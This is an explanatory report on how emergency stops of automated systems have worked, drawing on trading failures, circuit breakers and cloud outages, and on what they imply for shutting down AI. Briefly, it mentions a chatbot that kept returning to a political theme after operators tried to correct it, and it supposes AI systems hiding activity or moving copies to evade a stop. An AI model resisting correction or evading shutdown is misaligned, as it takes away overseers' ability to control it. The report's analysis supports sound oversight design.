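# How emergency shutdowns of automated systems have worked in practice, and what they imply for stopping AI

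## What it takes to stop software that is already running

An emergency shutdown means deliberately stopping an automated system that has begun to do harm. On a single computer this takes seconds, because the user can close the program or cut the power. But banks, cloud companies and AI developers run many copies of their software at once, in several data centres and sometimes on customers' machines. Engineers and regulators have repeatedly faced the question of how long it takes to stop every copy, after faulty trading programs, failed updates and self-copying malware. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, as lawmakers in several countries have begun to demand an off switch for it.

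British foreign-office officials asked a visiting AI specialist a common question: if the technology gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it? The specialist's essay on the exchange, *Can't we just unplug it?*, names six properties that make a system hard to switch off: it gains power quickly, people notice the harm late, it has spare parts that take over from failed ones, others depend on it, it can defend itself, or it multiplies. Engineers include spare parts deliberately because they regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and they plan for the service to survive if someone pulls the power cable from some of its machines. Strong AI systems likewise run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," in the words of Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

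A kill switch is a control that engineers build in advance so that someone can quickly halt all or part of a system. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a study of kill switches for AI, traces the idea to industry: emergency-stop buttons, dead-man's controls that act when the operator lets go, and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. A switch also needs someone to use it, as an escalator accident described in *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) shows. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and the steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When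 the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

### The five stages of a stop

Stop time is the time from the first harmful action to the last, across all running copies. It has five parts:

*stop time = noticing + diagnosing + deciding + reaching every machine + taking effect*

First, a person or a monitoring program must notice that something is wrong. The operators must then find out which program, machine or account is responsible, decide that the benefits of stopping it outweigh the drawbacks, and get consent from whoever has the authority. The stop command must reach every machine that runs a copy of the program and take effect on each one, which can mean waiting for the program to finish a task or cancelling jobs it has already scheduled elsewhere. When these stages overlap, the total time is shorter than the sum of the time each one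 takes.

Cloud companies measure how long outages last in a similar way. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, Martin Check, an engineering manager at Microsoft's Azure cloud, adds up the time to detect a fault, the time to engage the right engineer and the time to fix the problem to get the "time to mitigate". His team found that detection took ten times as long when customers discovered an outage before the monitoring did. That happens often with AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services from June 2020 to February 2024, against 13.7% in other cloud services. More sensitive alarms would catch faults sooner but would also raise more false alarms, which already made up 11.0% of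 the incidents that monitors raised for the AI services, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

Engineers can end an incident without first finding its underlying cause. *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, by Wang, Bansal and colleagues, summarises a Microsoft study of the cloud services behind its Teams software. Faults in code or configuration caused about 40% of incidents, and engineers ended nearly 80% of those without repairing either. They could, for example, move traffic to healthy machines and look for the bug afterwards. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, advises every team to keep one or two such all-purpose measures ready and maintained. For an emergency stop, then, engineers mainly need to identify what to turn off. Manual work still slows things down at this point, and it accounted for 30% of the delay in the Teams incidents.

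Outage figures are a poor guide to how long it takes to decide on a stop, because they include that time in the time to engage or to fix. There is also little to argue about in an outage, since nobody wants it to continue, and more to argue about when a stop would take a working and profitable service away from its users. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April 2025, and longer than about 49 hours in May. These times ran until the service was healthy again, whereas the harm from a harmful program can end well before that, when the last copy halts. The figures therefore show how slowly people can work through a fault in a complex AI service, not how long a stop takes.

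### Harm as rate times time

If a system does harm at a constant rate, the total is simple to work out:

*harm = rate × stop time*

In an invented example, a shop's refund program develops a fault and wrongly pays out $1,000 a minute, spread evenly over ten servers. Staff take 30 minutes to notice, 15 to find the program, 10 to get a manager's approval and 4 to send the stop command to all ten servers, and the command takes 1 more minute to work. The stop time is 60 minutes, and the shop loses $60,000. A kill switch that worked instantly would eliminate the last two stages and save $5,000. An alarm that alerted staff after 3 minutes instead of 30 would save $27,000.

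Suppose now that the command misses one server and nobody finds out for another two hours. That server is a residual copy, meaning a copy that still runs after someone has declared the stop. Stop time lasts until the last copy's final harmful act, so it triples to 180 minutes. The loss rises only to $72,000, because one server wastes $100 a minute. When copies stop at different times, the total loss is the sum of each machine's loss rate times its running time.

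The formula suits a malfunction that repeats at a fairly steady pace, as the faulty trading program at the US firm Knight Capital roughly did. It understates the danger from a program that copies itself, because the rate then grows exponentially. It is also of little use when a single act does all the damage. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI system sells off a person's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The trades are complete before anyone notices, and unwinding them is slow and costly.

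### What "off" means

Many software faults begin with a recent change, and the quickest fix is often a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier version or setting that worked. Google's engineers used one on 27 April 2022, after a configuration change delayed Gmail messages around the world. They restored service for all users within an hour and five minutes, according to the incident report reproduced in *CloudIR-Bench*, a public collection of such reports (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026). In the severe AI-service incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, engineers used a rollback in 15.2% of cases and wrote new code in 7.6%.

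A rollback keeps the service running but requires an earlier version that was harmless. Without one, operators can still use a kill switch, but users lose whatever the halted part was doing for them, which can itself be dangerous. A chemical plant that loses power in the middle of a reaction may explode or release toxic gas, and a car whose driving software quits on a motorway still needs something to steer it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the need to hand critical tasks such as driving to another system after a shutdown among the difficulties of off-switches for AI. Engineers therefore design for a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no harm, which is not always the same as being switched off. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state",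 but Perez points out that the Act does not specify what counts as one.

Machine builders use more exact terms. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The motor maker JVL and the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, in *Stop Categories*, both reproduce them for their customers. The right-hand column below adds a rough software equivalent.

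| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough software equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once; the stop is uncontrolled | Cutting a server's power or killing the program mid-task |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped | Finishing or cancelling open tasks, then shutting the program down |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | Pausing the program while it stays loaded and logged in |

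According to JVL, an emergency stop must belong to category 0 or category 1, and the builder chooses between them by assessing the particular machine's risks. The stop must also override every other function. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, explains that category 2 is for changing operating modes, not for danger. This makes sense because a machine that still has power can start moving again. Similarly, a paused program that keeps its passwords and network connections can start acting again. A demand for an AI "off switch" could mean any of these three categories, which differ in what they interrupt, what they leave unfinished and how easily the system can resume.

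### Who controls the machines

The hardest stage of a stop depends largely on who has access to the computers. Four arrangements cover most of the historical cases.

In the simplest case, one operator runs its own software on its own machines, as Google does with Gmail. The operator can in principle reach every copy without an outsider's agreement. It does so through a control system, which is the software and accounts that engineers use to change or halt the machines running the service. Stopping the software depends on the control system still working during the emergency.

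A vendor has less control over software that runs on its customers' machines. It can stop distributing a bad update and publish a correction, but the correction reaches only computers that are switched on, connected and able to accept it. The vendor depends on thousands of separate owners, each with their own staff and priorities, to fix the rest.

On a stock exchange or a railway, many parties act on a shared system under a supervisor. An exchange can suspend trading for everyone without access to any trader's program. Stopping these systems takes time because the parties have to coordinate. Perez describes how a passenger's alarm on a train must reach the driver, who must then brake in accordance with the signals while controllers manage the trains behind.

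Some programs have no cooperative owner. A worm copies itself from computer to computer on its own, and a botnet is a group of infected computers under one remote controller. The people who could issue a stop command do not want to, and the people who own the machines often do not know anything is wrong. Investigators have to find out which servers and addresses the operation relies on, and they usually need a court order before they can seize them. The harm can continue throughout, and Perez notes that faster judges would shorten only the wait for the court order.

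AI systems fall under more than one of these arrangements. A trained model is stored as weights, a file of numbers that a computer must load to run the model. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. When a developer serves a model over the internet, the weights stay in data centres that the developer owns or rents, so the developer is in a similar position to Google with Gmail. In the Microsoft service that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, a gateway receives each request, a load balancer assigns it to a machine, and an inference engine on that machine loads the weights and computes the answer. Operators can intervene at each point. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on inference, lists increasingly severe measures: slowing down access, suspending one customer, retiring one version of a model, and closing the whole platform. *Technical Requirements for Halting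 Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as relatively straightforward technically, as long as the AI remains inside data centres.

Agents are more complicated to stop because control over them is split between several parties. An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps, such as sending email, moving money or running code. The model only produces requests, and an ordinary program carries them out using the passwords of whoever deployed the agent, often a customer of the developer. The customer can cancel those passwords to block the agent's actions, whatever the model writes next. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product based on this principle, which according to Axios can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The developer can also cut off the model, and the cloud provider can shut down the computer the agent runs on. But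 none of the three can stop everything the agent has started on other people's systems, and they may not agree on whether to try.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Each download is a complete working copy on a machine the developer cannot access, and removing the file from the website does not stop that copy from running. Stopping it is like a vendor asking customers to remove a faulty product if the new holder is willing to delete it, and more like dealing with malware if not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditions for successfully switching off a dangerous AI: people identify the activity in time, it is confined to components they can reach, and interrupting it creates no greater hazard. Downloaded weights can fail the second condition from the day of release.

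### Limits of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about past shutdowns comes from post-mortems, the reports that companies write about their own failures. Tran and colleagues considered nine cloud providers and dropped three because most of their reports gave too little detail on causes and remedies. They also left out Amazon's cloud division because it had published only 17 reports, though these were thorough. Many reports from the remaining five providers stated only that the company had resolved the issue. Even the fuller reports seldom give separate times for each stage of the response. The Gmail report gives the start and end of a 65-minute fault and the times of two public notices, the first posted 62 minutes in. It doesn't give the time at which the engineers noticed the problem or decided to act. Researchers inside the companies see more detail but may publish less of it.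 Chen and colleagues could give Microsoft's repair times only in "time units" of undisclosed length.

Successful stops are also underreported, because a fault that someone halts in its first minute rarely makes the news. In the largest count of AI cases so far, Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents in which an AI system was central to the harm and found no stop in 972 of them, about 80%. Perez accepts that the rate of stopping is so low partly because the incidents came from a public database of things that had gone wrong. Averages from company records are weak evidence for a different reason. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report based on simulated incidents, Davidovič concludes that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or judging trends. The few individual cases with a documented timeline are better evidence.

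Almost all of these cases involve software that did nothing to avoid being stopped. Perez classed only two of the 1,213 incidents as resistance. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, a chatbot kept returning to a political theme after its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is close to a system that plans against its own shutdown. The stop times recorded at trading firms and cloud companies are for programs that stayed where they were and stopped when the command arrived. Those times are better treated as a minimum for an AI system that hid its activity or moved its copies elsewhere.

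## Triggering the stop: people and automatic limits in trading

In stock markets, a person who notices trouble can order an emergency stop, or an automatic rule called a circuit breaker can halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Regulators have published detailed timelines of failures under both methods. The best-known failure to stop a program by hand happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012.

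### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its 2013 settlement with the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

The fault was in code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Until 2003, Knight used a SMARS feature called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight then left the unused feature on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders even after the parent order was full.

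In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange retail-investor programme due to open on 1 August. Knight intended the code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. It installed the code on the eight SMARS servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

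At about 8:01 a.m., a Knight system began e-mailing a group of staff about a SMARS error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before trading started at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the retail orders correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order that reached it, however many shares it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10%, and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

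Senior staff at Knight saw when the market opened that large positions were building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell which system had produced the new ones. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures. It also did not display the account's limit, so anyone watching had to know it already.

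Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. So they searched for the bug while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. The earlier version still contained Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it on those servers too. Emergency controls can also have bugs, as happened later with a kill switch at the internet company Cloudflare.

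Knight could have ended the faulty trading by cutting SMARS off from the exchanges, even without knowing what Power Peg was. This would not have put the firm in a safe state, because it would still have owned the shares it had bought and owed the shares it had sold. But those positions grew with every minute spent searching for the cause.

### How soon a limit would have acted

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Together these unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, built up over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

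*$6,650 million ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second*

The 33 Account already had a limit of $2 million on its gross position, which counts purchases and sales together. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If it had, the limit would have tripped almost at once at the average rate:

*$2 million ÷ $2.5 million a second ≈ 0.8 seconds*

The true rate was probably lower at first, when only one of the eight servers was faulty. At an eighth of the average rate, a $2 million limit would have taken six to seven seconds to trip. Knight might also have needed a higher limit to keep the account's legitimate uses from triggering a halt on ordinary days. Even a $100 million limit would have tripped in about 41 seconds at the average rate. If the losses had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, at roughly $10 million a minute, a halt after 41 seconds would have limited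 them to about $7 million.

Knight could also have counted orders. The SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS received 212 orders and sent out millions, so such a check would have caught the fault without any data on prices or positions.

Knight had one automatic control on SMARS, its order router. The control limited how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight also had software that automatically shut down certain trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but had nothing similar for SMARS.

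### Pauses on the exchange

An exchange can halt trading without knowing whose program is at fault. The clearest example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the account that two US regulators published in 2010. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The program was set to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

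A rule like that can reinforce itself, because the program sells faster when others trade more. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and fewer than 1,050 buy orders were left in the market, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The safeguard detects chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. CME had set a permitted range of six index points for the E-mini, and a move beyond it triggered the pause. During the pause traders could enter, change and cancel orders but could not trade. The exchange then set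 a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning.

Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to recover. The program that had started the fall kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange had stopped the slide without identifying the seller or switching off its program. The exchange's owner credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders (CME Group, 2010). The company was praising its own system, but a joint advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well. It added that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

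The pause covered only the futures contract. Individual shares kept falling on other exchanges, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The US stock market had a market-wide circuit breaker, but its first limit was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading at that hour, because the limit did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

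Regulators and exchanges responded by adding limits at several levels. In June 2010 they began a trial of circuit breakers for single stocks (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*), which they later replaced with price bands that can pause trading in a stock. In 2012 they rewrote the market-wide breaker, which had already been revised before. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges and their industry advisers, describes the history of these revisions.

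| Rules from | Measured quantity | First halt | Further halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Fall in the Dow, in points | 250 points (about 12%): one hour | 400 points (about 19%): two hours |
| January 1997 | Fall in the Dow, in points | 350 points (about 5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (about 8.5%): one hour |
| April 1998 | Fall in the Dow, in per cent | 10%: up to one hour | 20%: up to two hours, or the rest of the day if late; 30%: rest of the day |
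| 2012 | Fall in the S&P 500, in per cent | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes; 20%: rest of the day |

The percentages for the early years show that the limit became outdated. The exchanges had set it in points, so as the Dow rose, smaller and more ordinary percentage falls were enough to trigger a halt. They raised the point limits in January 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, a fall of only 4.54% stopped the market for half an hour, and a second halt closed it for the day. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff found little evidence that the market had run short of buyers.

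### Rules for trading firms

In addition to exchange-wide pauses, firms must be able to stop some orders themselves. In the United States, the main rule requiring this is the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders are erroneous or would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

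Most of the rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, they mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight desk had lost nearly $7.5 million after it mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. The firm changed that system but did not consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and called the case its first under the rule.

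EU law is more explicit about the off switch. Under its rules on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to "cancel immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it is connected to. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. The requirement has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considered whether firms had to link all their systems to a single button. It defined the duty by what a firm must be able to do in an emergency, which is to pull any or all outstanding orders from any or all venues at once.

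The identification duty addresses one of Knight's problems, that staff could not tell where the positions in the 33 Account came from. Cancelling unexecuted orders would have helped less. SMARS kept trading and sending new orders, so a cancel command would have achieved little unless something also blocked the new ones.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have a kill function too. A venue must be able to cancel a member's orders when the member is technically unable to delete them and asks the venue to do it, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the venue or a regulator has suspended trading. A firm whose own controls have failed can therefore still have its orders cancelled, because the venue's kill function does not run on the firm's computers.

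### Citigroup's basket error, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading arm had many of the controls that Knight lacked, and they stopped most of an enormous mistaken order. Two UK regulators later fined the firm a total of nearly £62 million over its controls. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), the main sources here, explain in detail which controls worked.

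On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the order screen's field for the number of index units instead of the field for the basket's value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the total value, but its price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which matched the number the trader expected except for the sign.

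At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest reported soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. One soft block was supposed to warn about any basket worth more than $100 million, but it could not show the total because the price feed was down. The trader overrode the soft blocks without reading the whole list. A final box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

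Citigroup's trading algorithm began selling at 08:56:40. It split each order into small pieces to trade over the rest of the day, which limited the damage. The sales coincided with a sudden fall in European markets, and one broad index dropped just over 4% within five minutes. The trader opened a risk report at 09:07, saw a large and growing short position where there should have been a long one, and went back to find the error. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

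| What stopped the orders | When it acted | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Before trading | 58 | $248bn |
| Missing data or a closed market | Before trading | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic limits in the trading system | During trading | 242 | $163bn |
| The trader's cancellation | At 09:10:30 | 42 | $24.6bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the remaining $1.4 billion sold before the trader cancelled the order, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The order was live for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, selling an average of about $1.7 million a second. The trader took about ten minutes to notice the problem and another three and a half to find and cancel the order.

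The people whose job was to watch for such errors did not help stop this one. The desk that monitored the firm's own trades had handed that work to another team at 08:48 because staff were on leave. That team did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When it saw the market falling, it checked the newswires and phoned other desks to find out why, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The risk team e-mailed a warning at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

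Some of the automatic limits were weak as well. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. London had no such block. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York limit, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled all of it. Citigroup added one there 11 days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders on the day of the incident.

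The PRA notice also describes a May 2018 incident in which Citigroup's monitoring software did not rank alerts by size or urgency. Staff dealt with them one after another and missed an important alert, and the firm lost $2.7 million. In both cases the software detected a problem, but a person still had to pick out the important alert and act on it.

### The case against automatic halts

An automatic halt can do harm, particularly when people expect it. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move stopped trading for the rest of the day.

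The breaker went off on its first day, pausing trading at 1:12 p.m. for 15 minutes and then closing the market for the day at 1:33, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016). Three days later, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. After the restart, the index took only about two minutes to reach 7%, and the market closed at 9:59, less than half an hour after opening.

That night China's securities regulator suspended the system. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. It blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rushed to sell as the index neared the limit and so sped up the fall. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. Many in the US industry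 had said much the same about their own limits after the 1997 halts.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why a halt might attract prices in this way, using a model of a market with and without a breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so many are unwilling to hold as many shares into it, and the price has to drop until someone else will take them. As the limit gets closer, selling pressure and price swings increase, which makes a halt more likely.

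The team then examined trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicts, prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market neared its limit. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* summarises the findings and reports that Hui Chen, one of the economists, recommends wider limits in markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's, and triggers based on direct evidence of disorder instead of the price level alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* makes a similar suggestion, based on a separate mathematical model in which the attraction to the limit weakens if the trigger is how violently prices are swinging instead of how far they have fallen.

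The Chinese evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks that hit their daily upper price limit. It found on one measure that the limit's pull became six times stronger as the index neared the breaker's threshold, although only a small group of stocks was involved. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. But there was plenty of bad news that week, as the central bank had guided the yuan to its weakest level since 2011 and a ban on share sales by major investors was about to expire. The market rose the day after the breaker was suspended, but the regulator had also just announced new limits on those sales.

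### The halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker went off four times at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Each time, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities for 15 minutes. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect, in which prices are drawn towards a limit. It argued that such an effect should have pulled the reopened market towards the next limit, at 13%. Prices did fall further on all four days, but the lowest points were between about 8% and 12.2% down. On 11 March the index fell just over 6%, then rose without reaching the first limit.

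The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that prices were steadier afterwards. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied nine circuit-breaker events in six countries that month. They report that in most of them, trading volume fell and the market grew more stable as the limit approached.

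These replies are weaker than they first appear, partly because the exchanges were judging their own rules. Three of the four US halts also came within six minutes of the opening bell (on 16 March, after one second), which left hardly any time for a rush to build up during normal trading. Only 18 March, when the market slid for about two hours before the halt, gives much of a test. Chen doubts that the pauses were needed, because the data showed no obvious sign that the market had stopped working.

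The evidence suggests that a halt is most likely to cause a rush when an ordinary bad day can reach its limit and the halt could keep people from trading for a long time. China's second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first and closed the market until the next day. The US limits of 7%, 13% and 20% are farther apart, and the first two pause trading for only 15 minutes.

The March 2020 halts also allow a comparison between automatic and human triggers. The stock exchanges halted trading automatically when they received an electronic message. CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the message, so its staff had to stop futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. They could act quickly because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call before the index had fallen 7% and the rule left them nothing to decide. CME's halts still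 came about a minute after the index crossed the limit, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### What a trigger needs

The magnet effect depends on people who can foresee a halt and act first. Knight's router could do neither, so a limit on its orders would have carried no such risk. The main cost of a limit inside a firm is the false alarm, which interrupts a system that was working properly. Suppose a halt prevents a loss *L* when the fault is real and costs *C* when it is not, and that a proportion *p* of alarms are real. Halting on every alarm pays off if:

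*p × L > (1 − p) × C*

Knight lost about $460 million. If a needless halt of SMARS had cost $1 million (an invented figure), an automatic limit would have been worthwhile even if only one alarm in 460 had been real. Halting a whole stock market by mistake costs far more, which is a reason to make market-wide limits looser or keep the pauses short. CME could set a tight limit on the E-mini partly because a false alarm would have stopped trading for only five seconds.

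A workable trigger needs a quantity that a computer can measure while the system is failing. At Citigroup, the missing price feed disabled the warning about the basket's total value, and the order went ahead. A safer design would stop when a reading is missing. Citigroup's trading system already did this for some of the seven orders it rejected because of missing data or closed markets.

Someone then has to set a limit on the quantity in advance and keep it up to date. The Dow's point limits and Citigroup's 15% price limit both stayed in place after the conditions that had justified them changed. The limit also has to be connected to the stop. Knight's $2 million limit was not, and Citigroup's soft blocks could be overridden with one click.

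Finally, whoever or whatever triggers the stop must have authority to act before the cause is known. Knight's engineers spent the incident looking for a cause, and Citigroup's monitoring team spent it looking for news. If a rule had required them to disconnect the system once a position passed a certain size, they could have looked for the cause afterwards. People are better placed to decide when to restart, as Citigroup's monitoring desk could for suspended orders, because by then the harm has stopped and there is time to investigate.

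People are also still needed to trigger a stop when no instrument measures the harm. Trading software can check prices and positions every second, but a chatbot may give dangerous advice without changing any number its company tracks. A company can at least count the money an AI agent spends, the messages it sends or the files it deletes, and halt the agent when one of those totals passes a limit.

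## Getting the stop command to every machine

Once a person or an automatic limit triggers a stop, the command has to reach every machine that runs the software. Large internet companies can often deliver a command within seconds, but they have struggled when the fault also disabled the tools for sending it, as happened at Cloudflare, Facebook and OpenAI.

### How operators command a large service

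OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of computers that a program called Kubernetes manages as a unit. Each cluster has its own control system, called the control plane, and a data plane that does the work, such as answering ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's outage report, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the data plane can run largely without the control plane.

A control system also needs a channel that carries new settings to every machine. Cloudflare, which screens and delivers traffic for many websites, built one called Quicksilver. In 2019 it covered more than 180 cities, and 99% of changes reached every machine within about 2.3 seconds, according to Graham-Cumming's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (2019).

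Logins protect both the control system and the channel, since an intruder with access to them could shut down the whole network. But if the login service runs on the network that has failed, staff cannot log in to repair that network. This is a circular dependency, where a control depends on the system that has failed. Companies therefore set up break-glass access, an emergency permission that bypasses the normal login and approval steps.

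### Cloudflare, 2 July 2019

At 13:42 UTC Cloudflare released a new rule for its web application firewall, which checks web traffic for attacks. The rule contained a badly written search pattern that could take an enormous number of steps to evaluate. A simplified version of the pattern takes 23 steps to check a text of 3 characters and 555 steps to check one of 22. The rule was only on trial and blocked nothing, but machines worldwide still had to evaluate it, which used up their processing capacity and caused Cloudflare to lose about 80% of its traffic.

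An automated test raised the first alarm at 13:45. Some staff suspected a new kind of attack, and the London engineers left an internal talk to investigate. By 14:00 they had traced the problem to the firewall. At 14:02 someone proposed a "global terminate", a kill switch that disables one component across the whole network.

The switch was in an internal control panel. Staff logged in through Access, Cloudflare's login product, which had gone down with the network. Some staff had also lost their permissions, because a security feature cancels the credentials of people who seldom use the panel. The team had to use a bypass it had rarely practised. They sent the command at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

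| Stage | Time (UTC) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 13:42–13:45 | 3 |
| Diagnosing | 13:45–14:00 | 15 |
| Deciding | 14:00–14:02 | 2 |
| Reaching the machines | 14:02–14:07 | 5 |
| Taking effect | 14:07–14:09 | 2 |

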